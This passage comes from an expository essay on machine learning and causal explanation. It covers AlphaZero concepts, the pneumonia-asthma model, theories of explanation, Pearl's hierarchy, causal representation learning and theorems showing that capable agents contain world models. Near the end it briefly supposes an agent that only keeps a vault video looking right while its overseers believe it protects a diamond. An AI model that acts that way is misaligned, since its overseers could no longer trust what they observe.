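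This is a good reason to expect that people can learn some of them. But a concept can be far shorter than the list of cases it covers and still be too long for a person to learn. A tax code of several thousand pages compresses millions of decisions, and few people know all of it. A concept's length also depends on the vocabulary available to describe it, as it did for *green* and *grue*. A direction that uses a handful of AlphaZero's numbers has a short description in terms of those numbers, but each number might take pages to explain to a chess player.

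A teacher could introduce the missing vocabulary in stages. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model that works out what a player already understands and designs puzzles just beyond it. They warn that this needs a cooperative model, and that models often can't explain their own behaviour. This approach might extend what people can learn, but nobody yet knows how far.

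### What better play shows about the learner

A player who finds more of AlphaZero's moves matches it only by the weakest standard, which is giving the same answers more often. Even that measure is rough here. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In one drawn position, AlphaZero made a move that settled the draw at once. The grandmaster understood the move but called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because a human opponent might still have gone wrong. The scoring counts such a player as mistaken, even though the player and AlphaZero were aiming for different things.

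Kim and colleagues suggest testing more directly whether someone has learned a machine's concept by asking them whether it applies to new cases and comparing their answers with the machine's. They would use results, such as a player's rating, only when nobody can compute the machine's answer. For AlphaZero, the inequalities provide the machine's answer. Researchers could ask players to separate prototypes of one concept from equally difficult prototypes of another. They could also test every player on the concepts taught to all the players. If the lessons taught particular concepts, each player should improve most on the ones they had studied.

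It would also help to know whether AlphaZero itself uses the concept. For known human themes, Schut and colleagues pushed the network's activity along the direction they had found for each theme, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. They don't report the same test for the new concepts. To test whether a player understands a concept, a researcher could change the position. In the bishop puzzle, White's queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses without it. A player who has grasped the idea should change their verdict when the researcher moves the pawn back, while one who has only learned to expect surprising sacrifices probably won't.

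## Correlation and causal explanation

A learner can predict an outcome well without having learned what causes it. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die (Caruana, Lou et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

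The rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that their risk of dying fell below average. But a hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

The most accurate programs were neural networks. On one set of data, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they ranked the patient who died as higher risk in 86% of cases. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, did so in 77%. The researchers still chose logistic regression for real patients. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

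Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients from the same research to train a newer kind of model that people can read and edit term by term. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. A doctor can delete the term for asthma or make it positive, but the records don't show how large the term should be, because they mostly show what happens to asthma patients who receive intensive care.

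Caruana (2022) has since noted that the unedited model suits health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know what would happen without that care. Each would call the answer "risk", but the model's variable matches only the insurer's concept.

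### Expecting an event and explaining it

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. In his main model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, an explanation is a valid argument from true premises to the conclusion that the event occurred. At least one premise must be a law of nature. If the law is only statistical, the premises must make the event highly probable. By this standard, asthma might seem to explain why a patient survived pneumonia. Hempel could have replied that a pattern produced by hospital routine is not a law, but he never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from accidental regularities.

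A well-known counterexample avoids this difficulty by using a real law. Light travels in straight lines, so a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ,

where θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. At 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But the same law also lets us deduce the height from the shadow, since h = s × tan θ, and the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Wesley Salmon added the case of a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so we can deduce that he won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

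Salmon first tried to solve the problem with statistics, by counting a factor as explanatory only if it changes the probability of the outcome. This rules out the pills as an explanation, because a man's probability of getting pregnant is zero with or without them. But different arrangements of causes can produce the same probabilities, so the probabilities cannot always show which factor is the cause.

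Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that an explanation must show how the outcome would change if conditions were different. A pole's height explains the length of its shadow, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, because someone could lengthen the shadow by holding an umbrella near its tip, and the pole would stay the same height.

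The change must be what Woodward calls an *intervention*. To test whether X causes Y, an intervention must be the only reason X changes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. When the air pressure falls, a barometer's reading drops and a storm often follows. The fall in pressure is not an intervention on the reading, because it affects the weather other than through the reading. Turning the dial by hand is an intervention, and it doesn't cause a storm.

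A generalization can explain something only if it stays true under at least some interventions. Woodward's example of one that doesn't is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes", since putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* contrasts this with a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. The rule has exceptions, but it still explains the pull of a moderately stretched spring. This standard suits medicine and biology, where few generalizations hold everywhere.

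On Woodward's account, asthma may really have been a cause of survival in the hospital data, because having asthma got patients into intensive care. The rule was still a bad guide to treatment, because it held only while doctors kept providing that care, and the prediction was meant to help them decide whether to provide it. A person using such a rule therefore needs to know both that the relation is causal and which changes would make it stop holding.

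One objection is that Woodward's definition of an intervention already uses the word "cause". Woodward accepts that this prevents him from defining causation in non-causal terms, but replies that we can test one causal claim while assuming others. An experimenter who turns a barometer's dial to test whether it affects the weather must already believe that her hand does not affect the weather in some other way.

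Critics have also objected that a more detailed explanation always answers more questions about what would have happened, so the most detailed explanation would always be the best and human concepts such as temperature would be inferior. But a coarser concept can carry causal information that a list of details lacks. When a gas expands into a larger container, for example, an explanation in terms of volume, temperature and pressure includes the fact that countless other molecular paths would have led to the same final pressure, which a record of every molecule's actual path leaves out.

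### Explanation as unification

Philip Kitcher held that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, an account that does not start from causes. Newton's theory, for example, accounts for motion on Earth and in the heavens in the same way.

This account can explain why the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the pole's height. People already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and stars by how these things formed and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, because many things have no shadow to measure. Kitcher concluded that causal claims reflect our success in unifying what we know rather than an independent order of causes. If so, a network that predicted a wide variety of events from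 a few compact patterns might already have much of what an explanation requires, even without any information about interventions.

Kitcher's account has difficulty with theories that unify equally well in both directions. Newton's laws let an astronomer calculate where the planets will be next year from where they are now, or where they are now from where they will be next year. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, but people ordinarily think that only the first explains anything. Kitcher claimed that unification accounts for our ordinary causal judgments, which do have a direction, so replying that fundamental physics has no direction of explanation does not address the problem.

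Scientists value unification, and Woodward's account gives it less weight. But unification would not have helped the hospital, because the link between asthma and survival was a real pattern in the records, and a compact summary of them might well include it.

### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl put reasoning about interventions into mathematical form. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the standard definitions. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and from noise:

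Vi = fi(direct causes of Vi, Ui).

The noise Ui stands for everything outside the model that affects Vi, and the model includes a probability for each combination of noise values.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. X no longer depends on its usual causes, so any later difference in another variable must come from X.

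A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. To calculate one, we use what actually happened to work out which noise values are possible. We then replace the equation for X and run the model again with those noise values.

Pearl arranged the questions that such a model can answer into three levels, known as the ladder of causation or Pearl's causal hierarchy.

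| Level | Notation | Question about pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y given x) | How many patients with asthma die? |
| Doing | P(y given do(x)) | How many would die if the hospital sent them all home? |
| Imagining | P(y under x, given that x′ and y′ happened) | Would this patient, who survived in intensive care, have died at home? |

According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), higher levels determine lower ones. Counterfactuals determine the effects of every intervention, and passive observation is the case in which nobody intervenes.

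Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug for which the levels lead to opposite conclusions about whether to prescribe it. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The records make the drug look good for everyone because doctors give it mainly to the patients it helps. At the third level, only about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had taken it.

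### The barometer and the storm

A smaller example shows exactly what observation leaves open. Suppose that a barometer reads low half the time, and that storms follow 80% of low readings and 20% of high ones. Someone who records many days will find these frequencies:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 40% | 10% |
| High reading | 10% | 40% |

In one model, the reading causes the storms. A low reading produces a storm with probability 0.8, and a high reading with probability 0.2. Forcing the barometer to read low then gives

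P(storm given do(low)) = 0.8.

In another model, air pressure causes both. The pressure is low half the time, the barometer always shows it correctly, and storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.2. Forcing the barometer to read low does not affect the pressure, which is still low only half the time, so

P(storm given do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

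Both models produce the same table of frequencies, so data from more days would not favour either one. People reject the first model because they know how barometers work, which the table does not show. A forecaster who only reads the barometer can use either model, but predicting whether adjusting the barometer would prevent a storm requires the correct one.

### What experiments leave open

Experiments can leave a similar gap. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide whether to treat each patient. Let X be 1 if they treat the patient and 0 if they don't, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Each patient has a hidden trait U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

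In the first model, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, Y = X xor U, so the patient recovers if exactly one of X and U is 1. The treatment then cures every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and keeps ill everyone who would otherwise have recovered.

| U | X | Y if Y = U | Y if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

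The four rows are equally likely. In both models, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Treating everyone or treating nobody would also give a recovery rate of one half, so the models make the same predictions for every intervention on X.

If a patient had the treatment and did not recover, then in the first model U must be 0, and the patient would have stayed ill without the treatment too. In the second model, U must be 1, and the patient would have recovered without it. Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models to show that a trial that finds no effect can't settle whether the treatment caused a particular patient's death.

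The gap exists because nobody can observe U. If doctors had a blood test for U, they could repeat the trial on patients with U = 1. In the first model all these patients would recover, and in the second only the untreated ones would. What an experiment can show therefore depends partly on which variables the experimenters can measure.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. In their terms, a higher level *collapses* into a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model of the same observable variables that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that the levels almost never collapse, in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all such models has zero probability of having a collapse.

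Observations alone never determine the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another that fits the same observations and gives different effects. In special cases, however, the effects of interventions do determine counterfactuals. If Y copies X, then setting X to each of its values reveals the whole mechanism and settles what would have happened. Many human devices, such as light switches, come close to this. The mechanisms of the world are not drawn from a smooth distribution, so we cannot infer from "almost never" how often a scientist or a machine will meet such a case.

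Like Locatello and colleagues' theorem about the factors behind pictures, this one limits what a learner can infer without further assumptions. Someone who knows which variables directly affect which others can often calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone, so, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, the theorem is not a general impossibility result.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews assumptions that can make it possible to tell causal models apart using data, and gives an example in which X affects Y and Y affects W. If each step halves the change, raising X by one unit raises W by 0.25. When the noise follows a bell curve, the same data also fit a model in which Y causes both X and W, so raising X does not change W. When the noise has a different shape and some other conditions hold, researchers can use the data to tell the two models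 apart. Theorems on learning causal structure rely on assumptions of this kind.

The theorem also concerns what information the data contain, however they were collected. A set of weather readings contains only observations, but a library also contains reports of experiments and statements such as "moving the needle does not change the weather". Someone could learn about interventions by reading these without performing any. The theorem therefore does not show that a language model trained on text must lack causal knowledge, and only tests of such models can show what they have learned.

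### How people judge causes

People distinguish observing an event from intervening on it, much as the formal account does. The psychologists Steven Sloman and David Lagnado described simple causal systems to people and asked them to draw inferences. Participants tended to conclude that an event's usual cause was missing if the event failed to occur, but were much less likely to conclude this if someone had prevented it.

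Other experiments have found that people depart from the standard formal account. In that account, two effects of one cause give no information about each other once we know whether the cause is present, provided that nothing else connects them. Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about imaginary kinds of things whose features caused one another. Even when participants knew whether the cause was present, they thought one effect more likely if the other was there. In the storm example, this would be like knowing the air pressure exactly and still treating a low barometer reading as further evidence of a storm. Rehder and Burnett suggested that people assume a hidden mechanism links all the features of a kind. If so, the participants may have reasoned well from a different causal model.

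People depart further from structural causal models when they pick out *the* cause of an event. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. In a structural causal model of the story, the two have the same role, because either could have prevented the shortage by not taking a pen.

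Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think that people consider what would have happened if everyone had behaved normally, which brings to mind the professor's action but not the assistant's. Others think that participants take "caused" to mean "is to blame for". Blame is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people also say that a struck match caused a fire and rarely mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both and nobody would blame either. Some researchers have extended structural causal models to rank events by how normal they are, which brings the models closer to human judgments.

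A simple counterfactual test can also give the wrong answer about what caused a single event. If Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock would have hit it, people say that Billy broke the bottle. The test implies that he did not, because the bottle would have broken even if he had not thrown anything. Woodward set such cases aside and wrote only about explanations of general patterns.

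People also have preferences among causal explanations that are all correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Tania Lombrozo, who found that people prefer explanations based on relations that continue to hold when circumstances change. This fits Woodward's account well. Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng found that when an effect has one candidate cause, people prefer to describe the cause at the level that maximises

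Δp = P(effect given cause) − P(effect given no cause).

Suppose that 90% of people who eat shellfish get a rash, compared with 10% of everyone else. The difference for "shellfish" is 0.8. People who eat prawns also get the rash 90% of the time, but the rate among people who don't eat prawns might be 40%, because some of them eat crab or mussels. The difference for "prawns" is 0.5. Both descriptions are true, but "shellfish" better separates the people who get the rash from those who don't. The cause we identify therefore depends partly on the concepts we use, and a machine that sorted foods differently might identify a different cause from the same cases.

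The notion of cause a machine should match depends on the task. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment would change, so the formal account is the better standard. Someone who asks a machine what caused the shortage of pens probably wants to hear about the professor, and the machine has to know who was allowed to take the pens to give that answer.

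## When a learner must recover causal structure

The barometer example showed that observations alone don't determine what an intervention would do. A learner might still acquire causal knowledge if its data include interventions, and researchers have proved theorems about when it could find the causes this way. It might also acquire causal knowledge if it has to keep making good decisions while somebody changes its surroundings. Researchers have proved that an agent that succeeds at this must already have found the causes.

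### Hidden causes behind raw data

In the barometer example, the variables already had names. A camera supplies only pixels, and a gene sequencer only counts. *Causal representation learning* tries to find the causes behind such data, along with the relations between them. Its standard model has two parts. Hidden causes Z1, …, Zd influence one another as in a structural causal model, and an unknown *mixing function* g turns them into the observations:

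X = g(Z).

The methods for separating a disc's width from its brightness assumed that the hidden factors were independent. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, point out that people also distinguish things that tend to occur together, such as sinks and mirrors in pictures of bathrooms. A sink and a mirror are separate because someone can take away the mirror and leave the sink. Causal representation learning therefore looks for variables that one can intervene on separately.

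The usual goal is to recover the true causes *up to permutation and rescaling*, the form of identifiability described earlier. The learned variables may differ from the true causes in order and units, but no learned variable may mix two causes.

Squires and colleagues give a small numerical example that shows why one intervention may not be enough. It could describe two processes in a cell, where Z2 suppresses Z1 and a laboratory measures only X1 and X2:

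Z2 = ε2, Z1 = −Z2 + ε1,

X1 = −2Z1 + 2Z2, X2 = 2Z1 − Z2.

Here ε1 and ε2 are independent noise with variance 1. A rival model replaces Z1 with the sum W = Z1 + Z2. Since W = ε1, it is independent of Z2, so in the rival model neither process affects the other. Both models produce the same measurements, because X1 = −2W + 4Z2 and X2 = 2W − 3Z2.

| Condition | Variance of X1 | Variance of X2 | Covariance |
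|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 13 | −16 |
| Variance of Z2 reduced to 1/4 | 8 | 6.25 | −7 |
| Z1 cut off from Z2 | 8 | 5 | −6 |

Both models fit the first two rows, so an intervention on Z2 doesn't distinguish them, but it does reveal Z2. The inverses of the two rows' covariance matrices differ by 3 in every entry. This shows that the intervention acted on the data only through X1 + X2, which equals Z2.

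The last row adds a *perfect intervention* on Z1. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but may leave it random, and here Z1 keeps a variance of 1. The rival model could fit this row only if the intervention had created a link between W and Z2. Perfect interventions only remove links, so the three rows together rule out the rival.

### One intervention for each cause

Squires and colleagues proved that this works for any number of hidden causes, under these assumptions:

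- The hidden causes affect one another linearly.
- The observations are a fixed linear mixture of the causes, with no added noise and no loss of information.
- The learner has data without interventions, plus data from one perfect intervention on each cause.
- Each intervention acts on only one cause.

The learner can then recover the causes, the links between them and the target of each intervention, up to permutation and rescaling, without knowing the targets in advance. Squires and colleagues also showed that one intervention per cause is necessary in the worst case, because if even one cause has no intervention, two different models fit all the data in some systems.

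A *soft* intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. With soft interventions, their method recovers only which variables are upstream of which, not which links are direct.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) proves that one perfect intervention per cause is still enough when the causes affect one another nonlinearly, if the mixing is linear. For a general mixing function, two per cause are enough. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) covers linear systems with more hidden causes than observed variables. One perfect intervention per cause is then enough if the noise does not follow a bell curve, but variances and covariances alone are no longer enough to recover the causal structure.

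*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows nearly any smooth mixing function that loses no information. It also allows soft interventions that change several causes at once, without telling the learner which ones. The learner has data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or drugs, and some causal mechanisms differ between them. If each cause equals a function of its direct causes plus bell-curve noise, and the environments vary enough, the learner can recover every link between the causes.

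The more general result has two drawbacks. First, it requires many environments. For five causes that all depend on one another directly, one of its conditions alone requires at least 21, while Squires and colleagues need six. Second, a learned variable may blend a cause with any of its direct causes that also directly affect everything that cause affects. For example, if a heater warms a room and the room's temperature affects nothing else in the model, the learned "temperature" may blend the temperature with the heater's setting. Someone who increased that variable would not know which of the two had changed.

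Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, bring many such results into one framework and ask when a model that fits the observed conditions must also be right about new ones. For each condition a, they compare the probability of a hidden state c with its probability in a baseline condition:

log p(c given a) − log p(c given baseline).

If two models agree on every observed condition, some translation between their hidden states preserves these differences. The models also agree on a new condition exactly when the translation preserves the new difference too. Suppose researchers have tested two drugs separately, and both models assume that the difference for the combination is the sum of the separate differences. The models must then agree about the combination, even if their hidden variables are not the same.

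In all these theorems, a cause is whatever the interventions can change separately. In the disc example, a learner would recover width and brightness if the laboratory had one dial for each. If one dial made the disc wider and brighter and the other made it wider and dimmer, the learner would recover those two combinations. The learner therefore recovers human variables only if the interventions change them one at a time. Experiments that people design often meet this condition, but differences between hospitals meet it less often.

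### How the methods do on real data

The true causes behind real data are rarely known, so researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial data. *CausalVerse* (2025) describes having to choose between realism and precise evaluation, and offers realistic simulated scenes whose causes are known.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) found a way to use real data as well. They built a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. They control the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters, and a causal method should recover these five quantities from the pictures and sensor readings. An ordinary network trained with the right answers could recover them, which shows that the pictures contain the information.

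One method received 10,000 pictures from each of six environments. Gamella and colleagues measured how closely its variables correlated with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.891 on simulated pictures of the tunnel but 0.285 on real ones. On the real pictures, the method also found very different causal links each time it ran. The simulator had no noise, as the method assumes, while the real lamp flickers and the camera makes small errors. Another method could not separate the angles of the two filters, even though its inputs included readings from a sensor that measured one angle almost exactly. Most of the methods tested failed even on the simulated data.

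A failure on such a simple device is strong evidence that a method isn't ready for harder cases. Success would have been weaker evidence that it is ready, and the experiment tested only part of the theory, because Gamella and colleagues chose the causal relations among the five inputs themselves. Li and colleagues describe a weaker and often more realistic goal of recovering groups of causes without separating the members of each group. For example, a method might find a pair of variables that together give both filter angles.

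The amount of data is another problem. Squires and colleagues had measurements from 90,000 lung cancer cells. To test their method against a known answer, they fitted a model to these cells and generated between 1 million and 100 million artificial samples from it. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) say that researchers have studied estimation from limited, noisy data much less than identifiability. Their own method recovers hidden variables more accurately than the alternatives they tried, but a person has to tell it which hidden variables affect which others and which ones each intervention acted on.

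### Reading causes from an agent's choices

A learner may also need causal knowledge to act well when circumstances change. The program that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have failed if hospitals had stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model.

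In their setting, an agent may observe some variables, makes one decision, and receives a *utility*, a number that measures how good the result is. Its *regret* is the gap between its average utility and the best possible average. The theorem assumes the following:

- The variables that describe the environment include every common cause of any two of them, and each has a finite number of values.
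- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. Classifying a picture meets this condition, but steering a robot usually doesn't.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.
- The agent has low regret after every *local intervention*, which sets, shifts or otherwise changes a variable without reference to the others. It must also have low regret when chance decides which of several such interventions takes place.

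The agent learns what the intervention was but can't practise in the changed environment. If its decisions are always optimal, they determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect utility, including those the agent never observes. The theorem fails only for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

The proof finds the causal model by looking for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a captain who must decide whether to cancel a trip. If a storm comes, cancelling is worth 9 more than sailing, and if no storm comes, it is worth 1 less. The captain can see neither the barometer nor the sky, but knows the following. With probability q, someone will force the barometer to read low and leave the weather alone. Otherwise, someone will force the barometer to read low and also prevent any storm. If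 p is the probability of a storm given do(low), the advantage of cancelling is

q × [9p − (1 − p)] − (1 − q) = 10pq − 1.

A captain who makes the best decision will therefore start to cancel when q reaches 1/(10p). An observer can vary q, note where the decision changes, and calculate p. Doing the same with high readings shows whether the reading affects the weather. The two models of the barometer from the earlier example give different results:

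| Model | Value of q at the switch, low reading | Value of q at the switch, high reading |
|---|---|---|
| The reading causes storms | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Air pressure causes both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With more variables, the observer starts from those that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes. At each step, the observer fixes all the other variables to find which of them influence the current one.

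When the agent's regret (how far it falls short of optimal performance) is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

### How demanding the conditions are

The theorem covers interventions on every variable in the environment, so it requires the agent to make good decisions even in cases no real captain faces, such as when someone might prevent a storm. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle fewer changes would have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not show which part.

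The theorem's assumption is also close to its conclusion. An agent that chooses well after hearing that someone has forced the barometer to read low must already treat forcing a reading differently from seeing one. Richens and his co-authors remark in a later paper that assuming good behaviour under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". The theorem is still informative, because it shows that good decisions about a single utility reveal every cause that affects that utility, not just the effects of a few interventions.

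The theorem also does not imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, an agent trained on them has no reliable way to choose between the models, and it will fail under some changes. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to a new setting therefore contains a hidden problem of causal discovery. The theorem links the ability to adapt and causal knowledge in both directions, so a limit on what the data reveal about causes also limits how well an agent can adapt.

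Researchers have begun to relax the conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. It also studies agents that are not told about a change and must work out from experience what sort of environment they are in. These agents have to keep the relevant information in memory.

### Agents with goals that take many steps

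Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A goal consists of up to n steps in a given order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

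If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an observer can calculate an estimate from the agent's choices whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when n = 101 and at most 0.006 when n = 10,001. So even an agent that fails often must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. But it may know almost nothing about a rare accident, because for P = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound allows an error almost five times as large as P.

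The observer gets these estimates by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot must try a sticky door ten times. Its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If the robot always chooses the likelier goal, and it chooses "more than 6" when r = 6 and "at most 7" when r = 7, the door's chance of opening on each attempt must be between about 65% and 74%. More attempts narrow the range.

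Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

These results concern agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent cares only about the immediate result of its first action, even perfect choices do not usefully narrow down the probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose a robot wants a door to open at once and can press one of two buttons. It will press the first whether the buttons work 90% and 60% of the time or 40% and 10%, because it only needs to know which is more likely to work. It might also know the probabilities, but its choices do not show that it does.

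Choosing the likelier goal may also take less intelligence than the word "agent" suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It notes that if the original framework is applied unchanged to partly visible worlds, the goals in the proof mainly test whether an agent can tell which event is likelier when it moves at random, not whether it can find its way around.

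### How much causal knowledge the agent needs

An agent that can predict the results of its own actions has some causal knowledge, because choosing an action is a kind of intervention. But it may not know how the things around it affect one another. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light and a buzzer together. A robot can plan without knowing whether the light triggers the buzzer, the buzzer triggers the light, or the button controls both. It would need to know this to predict what the button would do if somebody removed the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

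*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the result for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal, and that may choose at random. If we also assume that choosing an action is an intervention, the agents' behaviour determines approximately what each action would do. It generally does not determine counterfactuals, such as whether the door would have opened if the robot had pressed the other button on the same occasion. To determine those, an observer would also need to know how chance events jointly affect the results of both actions.

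### Whose variables the agent uses

None of these theorems shows that an agent thinks in human terms. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer already knows the variables and the utility function, and the observer describes every intervention in terms of those variables. The captain's choices reveal the probability of a storm because the observer asked about storms. The agent might hold the same knowledge as blends, like the two that replaced width and brightness, and still make the same choices.

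The theorems come close to providing translatability, because an observer can use the agent's decisions to calculate causal facts in human terms without knowing how the agent represents them. But this is least useful where people most need it, in cases they cannot check, such as the perfect fake in the diamond vault. To know that an agent's regret is low, someone has to judge how good its decisions are, and in these cases people would have to assume what they wanted to find out.

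The observer could also be wrong about what the agent wants. If the true probability of a storm is 50%, the captain switches at q = 0.2. An observer who thought cancelling was worth 4 more than sailing in a storm, instead of 9, would calculate 1/(5 × 0.2) = 1 and conclude that a storm was certain. Likewise, someone who believes an agent is protecting the diamond, when it is only keeping the video looking right, will misread its choices.

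Nayebi proves that two agents will make the same distinctions if they both do almost perfectly on the same tasks and make no distinctions they don't need. The distinctions match only up to a one-to-one recoding, so the agents' variables can still differ as much as those of the two disc generators. The result also covers only distinctions that affect success in the tasks. An agent that sorts and stores jade doesn't need to tell jadeite from nephrite if both earn the same reward. Similarly, an agent that arranges contracts can reach low regret without any concept of consent if its score depends only on whether people sign.

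## Whether good predictors learn the causes behind their data

An agent that keeps choosing well when its surroundings change must have learned causes, but most networks are trained only to predict more data of the kind they have already seen. Such prediction can succeed without knowledge of causes. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses around the sun, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also covers cases the ellipses don't, such as how the Earth would move if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Researchers have used simulated planets to test whether a network learns only the orbits or also the law that explains them.

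### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was still only about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

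Vafa and colleagues used an *inductive bias probe* to test what the network had learned. The probe examines how the network learns something new. A learner that sees only a few examples has to rely on its inductive biases to generalize. If the network has a world model based on masses, positions and velocities, it should generalize using those quantities.

The test is easiest to follow in the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, briefly trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at the labels it gave to other sequences of moves. They did this for 100 random labellings and calculated two scores:

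respecting the board = P(same label given the same board),

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same label given different boards).

A network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first test and fail the second. Scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello games picked a legal move 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the board, the reconstructed boards often had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. The networks seemed to have kept the information they needed to predict the next move and lost some of the other information about the board.

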